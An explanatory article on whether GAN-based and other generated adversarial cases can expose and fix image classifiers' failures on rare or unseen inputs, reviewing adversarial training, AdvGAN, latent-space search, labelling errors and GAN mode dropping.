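# Can AI-generated adversarial cases cover fringe inputs? The limits of GAN-based training for robustness

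## What counts as a fringe input, and how generated cases are used

A machine-learning model usually does worse on inputs that are rare or absent in its training examples. Robustness is how well its accuracy holds up on such inputs, whether they arise by accident or someone designs them to cause an error. One way to improve the robustness of a model, called the target model, is to have a second model, called the generator, produce difficult inputs, and then train the target model on the ones it gets wrong.

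The generator has also learned from examples, so an input that is missing from the target model's training data may be missing from the generator's as well. The generated cases can then reveal many failures but miss the one that matters on the road or in the clinic.

### Three sorts of fringe input

Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000,000 camera images to recognize the meaning of traffic signs. A fringe input is an image that may occur in use but is rare or absent in the training images. For example, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists stop signs that are tilted, partly hidden or shown on an LED panel, and ones that a driver should ignore, such as a stop sign on a shirt or on the side of a bus.

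A stop sign half covered in snow is a rare case because it appears in the training data, but in only 20 of the million images. The sign reader can learn from those 20, but getting them all wrong would lower its accuracy by only 0.002 percentage points, so ordinary training does little to correct the errors. Testing may not reveal the problem either. A test set of 10,000 images drawn in the same way has about an 82% chance of containing no snowy stop sign, while a fleet of cars reading ten million signs would meet about 200 of them at the same rate. *Safety Cases* (2024) explains more generally that evaluation misses rare failures because a system usually handles far more inputs in deployment than anyone tried beforehand.

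None of the training images shows a stop sign lying upside down on a lorry bound for a building site, but they do include stop signs, lorries and objects lying upside down. Whether the model handles this new combination depends on whether it has learned the parts separately enough to put them together.

A temporary sign introduced after the company collected its data is a new kind of input. It has a feature, such as an unfamiliar symbol, that appears in no training image, and the sign reader may have no correct output for it.

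These sorts resemble the three types of shift that Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) used to compare 19 training methods in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They describe each image by a set of attributes, such as shape and colour, and ask how the frequencies of those attributes differ between training and use. In "low-data drift", some value of an attribute is much scarcer in training than in use, as with a handful of red shapes among thousands of blue ones. In "unseen data shift", the value has probability zero in training and more than zero in use. In "spurious correlation", attributes go together in training but vary independently in use. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives an example in which the training set holds only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts. A blue square is then a new combination, and a model meant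 to learn shape may have learned colour instead, since colour always gave the right answer in training.

An input's category depends on how it is described. Treating "upside down on a lorry" as a single attribute makes the input a new kind rather than a new combination. Splitting the temporary sign into a yellow background, a black border and some curved lines may show that every piece was already in the data. The division is still useful because a generator has to do something different in each case: produce something more often, combine things that appear only separately in its training data, or produce something that the data doesn't contain.

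What counts as fringe also depends on whose training data is meant. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025) distinguishes a "closed-set" generator, trained from scratch on the same images as the classifier, from an "open-set" one, a text-to-image model already trained on a large outside collection. The sign on the lorry is as new to a closed-set generator as it is to the reader, but an open-set generator may have trained on many images of it. Below, the three sorts are relative to the target model's data unless the generator's is specified.

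### The loop from generated input to retrained model

A generator first proposes inputs, such as ten thousand images of stop signs in bad weather. A search procedure runs the target model on them, keeps the ones it gets wrong, and often steers the generator towards similar cases. A person or a program then labels each failure with the right answer. The developers train the target model on the labelled failures, usually mixed with ordinary data to preserve what it has already learned, and repeat the process with the updated model.

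*Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) shows how generated images can be used to search for a classifier's failures. The team asked a text-to-image model for realistic photographs of a fly and ran a standard image classifier on them. A captioning model described the images the classifier got wrong, and the team used those descriptions as new prompts to see whether any raised the failure rate. The classifier mistook the fly for a bee in 0.0014% of images from the plain prompt, but in 0.72% when the prompt put the fly on a flower. The team sampled until it had 20 such mistakes, which at those rates takes about 1.4 million images with the plain prompt and fewer than 3,000 with the flower prompt. An image search then turned up real photographs that caused similar failures, so the problem was not limited to generated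 images.

In that set-up, the prompt names the animal, so it also supplies the label. But that label can be wrong for the task. A prompt that asks for a stop sign yields the label "stop", even when the sign is on a lorry and the car behind it should drive on. Training on that image with that label would teach the model to stop. New information can also enter the loop at the labelling step. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) argues that a model generating its own training data cannot systematically gain information about its inputs without fresh human data, feedback from an environment or a fixed independent checker.

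Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026), in *VisionPsy-Nano*, carried the process through to retraining a model. The model is small, with 460 million parameters, and answers questions about images on a phone. A much larger model acts as its teacher. In each round, the system draws images more often from sources where the small model has been failing, with a fixed exploration weight of 0.35 so that no source drops out. The teacher writes questions aimed at known weak spots, the small model answers, and the teacher grades the answers with the image in view and rewrites a catalogue of weaknesses. For the training data, the team started from failures on items that already had a trusted answer and threw out any teacher output that disagreed with it. The teacher also had to reach the same answer repeatedly from the image alone. Training on these targeted examples beat training on the same amount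 of generic data in all four areas the team measured. The search also found categories of failure missing from the starting catalogue.

That is a good result for the loop, but it could not find fringe inputs that depended on unfamiliar kinds of images. The teacher generated new questions about images from collections the team already held, so any kind of image missing from those collections was also missing from the search.

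Calling a method a "loop" can also overstate how iterative it is. *Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (2026), a study of finding camouflaged objects in photographs, selects the images that the model handles least confidently, generates similar ones, and trains again. The process has two rounds, a number fixed in advance, and the generator makes all its images once, before training starts. The targeted images did not help in this study, as the paper's full title states.

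### Generative adversarial networks

*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) uses "generative model" to mean a model that learns to estimate an unknown distribution from samples. Some generative models can assign a probability to a given image. Others, normally including GANs, can only produce samples.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method in 2014. It trains two neural networks together. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample and returns the probability that it came from the real data. The two networks pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

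$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real samples a high probability of being real, and the second is high when it gives generated samples a low one. Training alternates between adjusting $D$ to raise the total and adjusting $G$ to lower it. The paper compares $G$ to counterfeiters and $D$ to police, with both improving until nobody can tell fake banknotes from real ones.

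The mathematics of the ideal case shows what a GAN is for. If $p_g$ is the distribution of the generated samples, the best possible discriminator returns

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

With this discriminator in place, the generator does best when $p_g$ equals $p_{\text{data}}$. $D^*$ is then one half everywhere and the total reaches its minimum of $-\log 4$. The ideal generator therefore reproduces the data distribution, including how often each kind of image appears. Snowy stop signs make up 1 in 50,000 of the sign reader's data, so a perfect GAN trained on the same data would put about two in every 100,000 images. If a GAN generated them fifty times as often as they occur in the data, the ideal discriminator would give each one only a 2% chance of being real, and training would push the rate back down. If the sign on the lorry has zero probability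 in the data, $D^*$ is also zero for that image, and the ideal discriminator rejects it outright.

Actual networks blend between neighbouring examples, so they do produce images that nobody photographed. They also have no guarantee of reaching the ideal point. The proofs assume that training can adjust the distribution directly, but in practice it adjusts network weights, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the usual convergence conditions then fail. Real GANs often leave out parts of the data, which is called mode dropping. There is no simple way to look up what is missing because, as Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge, a GAN contains no explicit formula for $p_g$.

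For images, developers have largely moved from GANs to diffusion models, which produce a sample by removing noise step by step and are easy to direct with a written description. GANs were always poorly suited to text, and Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021), in *Generative Models for Security*, rated them below transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, for that purpose.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

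"Adversarial" has a second meaning in this field, and Goodfellow and colleagues addressed the confusion between the two in the original GAN paper. The generator in a GAN produces samples that the discriminator misclassifies as real, which is an error about where the sample came from. An adversarial example is an input chosen because the target model misidentifies what it shows. A GAN image of an ordinary stop sign can pass as a photograph and still be useless as a test case, because the sign reader classifies it correctly.

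The classic way to make an adversarial example involves no generator at all. An attacker takes a real image and computes a small change to its pixels that raises the target model's error. Adversarial training does this continually during training, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

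Here $x$ is a training image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights of the target model and $L$ its loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. $S$ is the set of permitted changes. The inner maximization finds the permitted change $\delta$ that increases the loss the most. In practice, the algorithm starts from a random point in $S$, then repeatedly moves the pixels a little in the direction that increases the loss, bringing the result back inside $S$ if it has left. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the altered images. Researchers choose $S$ small enough that no change in it could alter the true answer, so the label $y$ never changes. This avoids the labelling problem but keeps the altered images very close to ones that already exist.

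$S$ is part of the threat model, the stated set of changes an adversary may make. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines the term more broadly to include the adversary's goals and knowledge of the system. Without a threat model, no one can test a claim of robustness. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models that act in the physical world, adds that attack success rates under different threat models are not directly comparable.

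Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the threat model. It is an upper bound on the share that would survive every permitted change, because a better attack might succeed where those tried failed. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing the exact share is intractable in general. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% in 2017, and by 2021 the top entry on the RobustBench leaderboard had reached 66.56%.

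That leaderboard lets each pixel value change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Snow on a stop sign turns red pixels white, which changes their green and blue values by well over a hundred steps. This is far more than the leaderboard allows, so a model could score well on robust accuracy and still misread the snowy sign. Carlini and colleagues write that robustness under small-change threat models does not imply robustness under more realistic ones, though a model that fails under the former will almost certainly fail under the latter too.

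### What it means to "cover" an input

The claim that generated cases cover the fringe can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

In the most literal sense, a generator covers a fringe input if it produces that input, for example if its images include stop signs half hidden by snow. Anyone can check this for an input they have already thought of.

A looser meaning is that the generator produces something close enough to teach the right behaviour. Images of signs splashed with mud or crossed by branches might train the sign reader to use whatever part of a sign is visible, so that it could read snowy signs without having seen any. This is the more useful property, and only a test on real snowy signs can establish it. The flies on flowers are partial evidence, since Wiles and colleagues found the same mistakes in real photographs. A generated failure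 can therefore stand in for a real one when the aim is to find a fault, but this doesn't show whether training on the generated images would repair it.

In the strictest sense, covering fringe inputs means putting a bound on the failures that remain, for example that a road-sign reader misreads no more than one sign in a million on the roads where it will operate. Producing many difficult cases does not by itself give such a bound, because a failure rate measured on generated images applies to the generator's output, whose mix of snow, lorries and sunshine differs from the road's. Sampling from the road is slow. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. A deliberate search for the worst case can do much better, but if it finds nothing, that supports a bound only over the inputs it was able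 to reach.

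## How a generator is made to produce cases a model gets wrong

A GAN trained on photographs of road signs mostly produces signs that a competent classifier gets right, so developers who want hard cases have to use the target model's errors somewhere in the process. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers did this by training networks to alter existing images, searching the outputs of already trained generators, and training generators alongside target models.

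### Networks that output a perturbation

Standard adversarial training works out a harmful change to each image afresh, in a series of small steps. In 2017 Lee, Han and Lee gave that job to a neural network, in a method they named the Generative Adversarial Trainer. In the general form of this design, a network $G$ takes an image $x$ and outputs a change $G(x)$ to its pixels. With $f$ as the target model and $L$ as its loss, the objective is

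$$\min_f \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f(x+G(x)),\,y)\right] \quad \text{with } \lVert G(x)\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

This is the adversarial-training objective, with the network $G$ doing the inner maximization and $\varepsilon$ limiting the size of its changes. In *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, Baytaş and Deb (2021) explain that Lee's network also receives the gradient of the loss, which shows how to change each pixel to make the answer worse.

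Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a discriminator. They trained the perturbation network of their system, AdvGAN, to minimize a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ falls as the target model's output gets closer to a wrong answer the attacker chose. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$ is the usual GAN objective with $x+G(x)$ as the fake image, so it falls as the altered image becomes harder to tell from a real one. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$ is zero until the perturbation passes a chosen size and grows from there. The developers balance the three terms with $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

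AdvGAN's main advantage was speed. Once trained, it produced 1,000 adversarial examples in under a hundredth of a second, while a method that optimizes each image separately took more than three hours. This speed matters if the target model is to be trained continually on new cases it gets wrong.

Xiao and colleagues also attacked models whose internals they could not see, by training a copy on the target's outputs and attacking the copy. When they trained the copy once, on ordinary images, their attacks on one CIFAR-10 classifier succeeded only 10.3% of the time. When they kept updating the copy with the target's outputs on newly generated cases, the success rate rose to 78.5%. Training on ordinary images alone had not made the copy behave much like the target on strange ones.

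Baytaş and Deb focused more on variety because, they argue, step-by-step attacks keep pushing images in similar directions, so the target model learns to resist one attack and little else. Their generator takes 640 random numbers as input, rather than an image, and turns them into a perturbation within the RobustBench limit of 8 steps per pixel value. The system then adds this perturbation to a training image. Without using labels, the generator learns to push the target model's internal representations of the altered images as far as possible from those of the originals, while the target model learns to keep the two close and to classify the altered images correctly.

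On CIFAR-10 this kept 94.2% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 87.3% for standard adversarial training. Its accuracy fell to 57.5% against a 20-step attack, 48.6% against a 100-step version, and 27.5% against a different 100-step attack devised by Carlini and Wagner. Standard adversarial training scored between 45% and 47% on all three. Against AdvGAN's perturbations, it scored 85.0%, compared with 72.4% for the newer method. Training on varied perturbations had evidently left gaps that a more persistent attacker could find, even when changing a known image's pixel values only slightly.

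### Searching a generator's latent space

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) generate adversarial images without starting from an existing photograph. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that the target model gets wrong and a person would get right, however far it is from a known image. One example is a stop sign made to fool a self-driving car, perhaps smaller than usual or in a different font, that a human driver would still recognize.

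They used a GAN that takes a class label $y$ and a random vector $z$ and returns an image $g(z,y)$. They point out that if such a generator were perfect, one could in principle list every failure of the target model $f$ by finding all the $z$ and $y$ for which $f(g(z,y)) \neq y$. That list would include every fringe input with a known label, but an actual GAN can produce only the images it has learned to make.

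The space of possible vectors $z$ is the latent space, and the search moves through it while the generator's weights stay fixed. Suppose the aim is a stop sign that the sign reader takes for a speed limit. The search begins at a random vector $z^0$ and adjusts $z$ to minimize

$$-\log f(\text{speed limit} \mid g(z,\text{stop})) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max(|z_i - z_i^0|-\varepsilon,\,0) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(\text{stop} \mid g(z,\text{stop}))$$

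The first term falls as the reader becomes more confident that the image is a speed limit sign. The middle term penalizes moving any of the $m$ numbers in $z$ more than $\varepsilon$ from its starting value. Song and colleagues warn that without this penalty, every search for a given class might end at the same image. The last term falls as $c$, an auxiliary classifier trained along with the GAN, becomes more confident that the image is a stop sign.

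Song and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against a network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened by adversarial training. The best published attack using small perturbations succeeded 10.4% of the time. Of the digits that Song's team generated, 85.2% fooled the network and still looked to human labellers like the digit requested. The failures were fairly specific to the network under attack, since five other classifiers read between 77% and 95% of these digits correctly.

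Because the GAN never adapts to the target model, it can run out of inputs that the model gets wrong. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that ordinary adversarial training quickly defends against Song's attack but failed to stop the paper's own method, which fine-tunes the generator against the target model. So when a fixed generator stops finding errors, the target model may only have learned to handle the kinds of input that generator produces.

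Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, search for a pair of vectors instead of one:

$$\max_{z,\,z'} \; L\big(f(G(z)),\, f(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{with } \lVert G(z)-G(z')\rVert \le 2\eta + 2\varepsilon$$

The two generated images must look alike, but the target model must classify them differently. $\varepsilon$ is the size of perturbation the model should withstand, and $\eta$ is how far a real image may lie from the nearest image the generator can make. Combined with ordinary adversarial training, the method raised accuracy on perturbed MNIST digits from the previous best of 91.88% to 96.26%.

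Comparing two outputs removes the need for a correct label during the search, but the search then misses any error that both outputs share. If the sign reader mistakes two similar snowy stop signs for the same speed limit, its answers agree and the search finds nothing. The argument for the defence also assumes that every real image lies within $\eta$ of something the generator can produce. An upside-down stop sign on a lorry may not, and raising $\eta$ enough to include it would also let in many pairs of images that should get different answers. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that a poor generator makes the attacker too powerful and the classifier "overly defensive".

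### Why some generated failures help and others harm

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, searched a more capable GAN called StyleGAN. It has separate inputs for style, which governs things like viewpoint, furniture and colour in a picture of a bedroom, and for noise, which governs fine detail. Writing $s$ for the style input, $n$ for the noise and $k$ for the class that the target model considers least likely, each step of the search is

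$$s_{t+1} = s_t - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_{s}\, L(f(g(s_t, n_t)),\, k)\right)$$

with a matching step for $n$. Each step makes the unlikely answer a little more likely, and the search usually fools the model in 2 to 10 steps. The team then trained the target model on equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images.

Accuracy on unaltered test images rose from 88.9% to 89.5% for a scene classifier, and from 95.7% to 96.2% for one that labels celebrity faces as male or female. When Poursaeed and colleagues also trained classifiers on examples made by Song's method, accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.3 percentage points on MNIST, 1.4 on photographed digits and 1.1 on celebrity faces. They attribute part of the loss to Song's requirement that two classifiers disagree about an image, which they say lowers image quality.

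This evidence is weaker than a direct comparison because the datasets and generators differ, and a digit classifier that starts at 99.5% accuracy has almost no room to improve. It still shows that training on generated failures can help or hurt.

Poursaeed's model was also more accurate on attacks it had not trained on. It averaged 42.1% across four such attacks, including recolouring and spatial distortion, while a model trained on small pixel perturbations averaged 13.0% on the four attacks that were new to it. The second model was still more accurate on small pixel perturbations, at 56.7% compared with 39.4%. These results support the looser meaning of coverage, in which a model learns the right behaviour on an unseen input by training on cases close to it.

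*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) helps to explain why quality matters. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and real images occupy only a small region of the space of all possible images. Researchers call this region the data manifold. To measure distances from it, the team built a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated, so they knew exactly which images could occur.

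Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold of legitimate letters almost at right angles. The legitimate letter nearest to each example was nearly always the image the attack had started from. Training on such examples makes the target model learn to handle noise patterns that never occur in the data, in addition to its actual task.

Stutz and colleagues then searched for failures on the manifold by moving through a generator's latent space. They argue that these failures are generalization errors, like mistakes on a test set, because more training data reduced both. Training on these failures considerably lowered test error on font letters, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller but still clear on handwritten characters, and it shrank further on pictures of clothing and faces, where their generators matched the real data less well.

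For clothing images, the team recovered the gain without a generator by searching for the shifts, rotations and other simple transformations that the classifier handled worst. They already knew that a pullover transformed in this way is still a pullover.

The benefit therefore depends on how well the generator matches real images in the region it is searching. It is likely to be smaller for fringe inputs, because the generator has few or no examples of them to learn from.

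### Training the generator, discriminator and attacker together

*Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2018) makes the target model part of the GAN. One output of the discriminator separates real images from generated ones, and another predicts the class. The second becomes the classifier that the developers want to harden. A generator supplies fake images, and an attacker adds small, bounded perturbations to the real ones before they reach the discriminator.

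Let $\mathcal{L}_S$ measure how well the discriminator separates real from fake, and $\mathcal{L}_{C_1}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{C_2}$ how well it classifies real and fake images respectively. Training adjusts the discriminator to maximize $\mathcal{L}_S + \mathcal{L}_{C_1}$ and the generator to maximize $\mathcal{L}_{C_2} - \mathcal{L}_S$. An earlier design also had the discriminator learn to classify the fakes, and Liu and Hsieh removed this because bad images gave it misleading lessons. Once the generator is good enough, a final stage trains the classifier alone on perturbed images of both kinds:

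$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\delta_{\max}} L(f(x+\delta),y)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{fake}}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\delta_{\max}} L(f(x+\delta),y)\right]$$

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a strong attack rose from 29.6% with standard adversarial training to 36.4%. On 143 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy rose from 8.3% to 13.7% under the strongest attack the team listed, and from 20.1% to 32.4% with no attack.

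Rob-GAN trains its generator to produce images that pass as real and that the discriminator classifies correctly, so the search for errors happens only in the attacker's small perturbations. Liu and Hsieh had found that adversarial training protects the area around each training image, but much less of the area around test images. They explain the gain by the generator filling in more images between the known ones. The improvement on unattacked photographs is consistent with that explanation, and later work with diffusion models used generated data in much the same way.

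*Adversarial Example Games* (2020) trains a generator to cause errors in a classifier that represents a whole family of models. In theory, the resulting attacks work on any model in the family without further queries. The classifier, trained against the generator, becomes robust to any attack that generator can produce, but it may or may not be robust to other attacks.

*VisionPsy-Nano* and *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, the 2026 systems described earlier, couple the generator to the target model more loosely, using the target's weak spots to guide what a separate model generates. Automated red teaming applies the same idea to text, with one language model writing prompts to make another misbehave.

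### The conflict between realism and error

AdvGAN and Song's search both combine a term that favours errors with one that favours realism. An idealized case shows what such a combination does to rare inputs. Take a generator that could produce any distribution of images $p_g$, and train it to maximize the target model's average loss minus $\alpha$ times the distance between $p_g$ and the data distribution $p_{\text{data}}$. If that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, the best solution is

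$$p_g(x) \propto p_{\text{data}}(x)\, e^{L(x)/\alpha}$$

where $L(x)$ is the target model's loss on image $x$. The generator takes the frequency of each image in the data and multiplies it by a factor that depends only on how badly the model does.

Suppose blurred signs make up 1 in 500 of the sign reader's data and snowy stop signs 1 in 50,000, and the reader misreads both equally badly. The generator will make both more common relative to easy signs, which is useful. But it will still produce a hundred blurred signs for every snowy one, because the objective doesn't reward rarity itself. The stop sign on the lorry has a starting frequency of zero, so multiplying that frequency by any factor still gives zero.

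Lowering $\alpha$ gives errors more weight and realism less. The generator's output then concentrates on the images with the highest loss, which a driver may never encounter. Real discriminators are also imperfect, so some of these images may be smears that the discriminator fails to reject.

Searching the latent space helps somewhat with rare cases. Stutz and colleagues note that with a perfect generator, their search finds hard images however improbable they are. But the search can move only a short distance from its starting point, and if it starts from random training images, only one start in 50,000 will be a snowy sign.

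Attempts to keep the images realistic narrow the search further. Poursaeed and colleagues trained only on images that fooled the model within 10 steps, because longer searches tended to produce unrealistic ones. Searches that altered the style took about 7 to 9 steps on average, so the limit must have removed a fair number of successful cases, including those furthest from their starting point. The discarded images may have included unusual but valid scenes as well as nonsense, since the number of steps doesn't distinguish between them.

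Realism and attack strength do not always conflict. When Xiao and colleagues removed the realism term from AdvGAN but kept the limit on perturbation size, the attack success rate on MNIST fell from 98.3% to 91.1%. They suggest that AdvGAN's examples may succeed because the images look closer to real ones. These attacks made only small changes to existing digits. The conflict matters more when the generator has to move well away from known images, as it must to reach most fringe inputs.

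### Knowing the right answer

A generated failure is useful for training only if its label is correct. An image altered by a perturbation network keeps the original image's label, which is safe while the change is small. In a latent-space search, the label is the class the developers specified, but the generator may not have produced an image of that class.

Selecting for failures makes this worse. Suppose a GAN is asked for 10,000 stop signs but draws a different sign in 100 of the images, and the sign reader misreads 1% of the other 9,900. The reader disagrees with the requested label about 200 times, but in about half of those cases it has correctly identified a sign that the GAN drew by mistake. If training then cuts the reader's error rate to 0.1%, only about 10 of roughly 110 disagreements are real failures. As the target model improves, wrong labels account for a larger share of its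 apparent failures.

Song and colleagues dealt with this by paying five workers to label each image and taking the majority label. Workers could also reject an image as illegitimate or as belonging to no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority matched the true label 99.6% of the time. On generated digits that had fooled two classifiers with mathematically certified defences, the majority agreed with the requested digit 86.6% of the time for one classifier and 88.8% for the other. For the digit 1, agreement was only 48.3% and 57.3%, so about half of the generated 1s counted as failures would have made bad training examples.

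The team chose digits and faces because they were easy to label, while other standard collections would have been more ambiguous for the workers. The auxiliary classifier in their search is meant to keep the image in the right class, but *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that the classifier cannot guarantee an image that looks realistic to a person. The classifier also learned from the same images as the GAN, so it is likely to be least reliable on unusual ones.

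Better generators reduce labelling errors. In Poursaeed's study, the majority vote of three workers matched the intended label for 98.7% of the images with altered style and 99.7% of those with altered noise. The style changes were bolder and had about four times the error rate, though both rates were low.

Stutz and colleagues count an altered image $\tilde{x}$ with original label $y$ as a valid adversarial example only if $y is still the most probable label for that image, meaning $p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x})$ for every other label $y'$, where $p$ is the true distribution of images. Nobody knows $p$ for real photographs, and the fewer examples there are of a kind of image, the worse any estimate of $p$ will be.

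Automatic checks can discard the inputs the search was meant to find. The repeated-answer test in *VisionPsy-Nano* removes many wrong labels but probably also removes odd images on which the teacher's answers vary. Human checkers can discard useful inputs too. If a generator produced a temporary road sign with an unfamiliar symbol, workers choosing from a list of known signs would probably mark it as none of them, and Song's procedure would count it as the generator's mistake.

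## Why generators leave out rare cases

A search can find failures only among the inputs its generator produces. Generators tend to produce rare cases less often than they appear in the training data, or not at all, and a GAN's training objective does very little to prevent this.

### How little an omission costs a GAN

Suppose a GAN reproduces the sign reader's million training images perfectly, except that it never makes a snowy stop sign. The discriminator receives an equal mix of real and generated images. Any snowy sign must be real. Every other sort of image is very slightly more common among the generated ones, because those sorts fill the space that the snowy signs left. The discriminator therefore does best by calling snowy signs real and everything else generated. If the missing sort makes up a share $e$ of the real data, this rule is right about every generated image and about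 a share $e$ of the real ones:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot e = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{e}{2}$$

For the snowy sign, $e$ is 0.00002, so the best possible discriminator is right 50.001% of the time, 0.001 of a percentage point better than guessing. The GAN objective also rises only slightly, by roughly $e \log 2$, or 0.000014, from its minimum of $-\log 4$.

The signal is even weaker in actual training, because the discriminator sees the data in small batches. A batch of 256 real images has about a 0.5% chance of containing a snowy sign, so about 199 out of 200 training steps give no evidence that snowy signs are missing. A flaw in how the generator draws ordinary signs shows up in every batch, and the two networks use their capacity on flaws of that kind.

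### How few images can pass for the whole distribution

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved a more general result about discriminators of limited size. It concerns the support of the generator's distribution, meaning the set of images it can produce. If the discriminator has $n$ parameters, a generator can bring the training objective within $\varepsilon$ of its best value with a support of only about

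$$\frac{n \log n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

images. A discriminator gives each image a score, and training compares the average score of real images with the average score of generated ones. In a large enough random sample of real images, the average score is close to the average over all real images. A network with $n$ parameters can express only a limited number of really different scoring rules, so a sample of this size matches the averages for all of them at once. A generator that produced nothing but the images in that sample would then satisfy every discriminator of that size. Giving the discriminator more training images doesn't help, since the limit comes from its capacity.

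The formula, which leaves out a constant, gives about 16 billion images for ten million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, far more than any training set contains. The theorem shows that a GAN can meet its training objective while producing a tiny part of what is possible, but it doesn't show that real GANs do.

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) uses the birthday paradox to estimate a generator's support, the number of distinct images it can make. In a room of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly over one half, although there are 366 possible dates. Similarly, if a generator can make $N$ equally likely images, a batch of about $\sqrt{N}$ will probably contain a duplicate. In the test, a program picks out the 20 most similar pairs in a batch, and a person judges whether any pair shows the same picture. If batches of size $s$ usually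 contain a duplicate, the support is probably around $s^2$ or smaller.

They ran the test on GANs trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. With DCGAN, a standard design, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. That puts the support below roughly 160,000 faces, fewer than in the training set. The duplicates didn't closely match any training photograph, so the GAN had not just memorized its data. ALI, a variant that also trains a network to turn images back into latent vectors, needed batches of about 1,000. This suggests a support of about a million, which is five times the size of the training set but still small for human faces. *Theoretical limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) later showed that ALI's objective has the same flaw in theory, since a generator with a moderate, finite support can come close to the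 optimum.

On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a GAN that produced the most realistic images then available generated duplicates in batches of 500 aeroplanes, but in batches of only 50 cars or frogs. In what they called a crude first test, Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of different sizes. They found that the variety of images grew almost in proportion to discriminator size before levelling off, much as the theory predicted.

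Uneven output can also produce duplicates. A generator that made one face 10% of the time and spread the rest of its output over billions of others would fail the test with a batch of 20. This matters more for finding fringe inputs than for ordinary uses of a GAN, because the billions of rarer faces would be the ones of interest. The test estimates how varied the bulk of the output is, but it can't be used to tell whether snowy signs are among the images. A person or a program has to examine the images to find out what is missing.

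### What GANs leave out of a picture

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019), Bau, Zhu and colleagues compared 10,000 generated scenes with 10,000 real ones. They used a segmentation network to label each pixel as one of 336 kinds of object, then added up the area each kind covered. People, cars and fences covered fewer pixels in scenes from a GAN trained on church photographs than in the real photographs. A GAN trained on bedrooms made too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps. Two random samples of real bedrooms differed only slightly, so chance does not explain the gaps.

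These totals show that a GAN underproduces people, but not what it draws where a person ought to be. The team therefore took real photographs containing people and searched for the closest image that the GAN could make. Searching the latent space of a large GAN often gets stuck, so they searched the inputs to its later layers instead. Those layers can produce everything the whole generator can and more, so the generator can't produce anything that they can't. In the reconstructions, the GAN had left out large human figures completely, continued the scene as if nobody had been standing there, and drawn the rest of the picture well.

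If the generator left out the people in a church square, someone checking the output by eye would find nothing wrong, because the empty square looks like a good photograph. A smeared face would at least suggest that the generator has trouble with faces.

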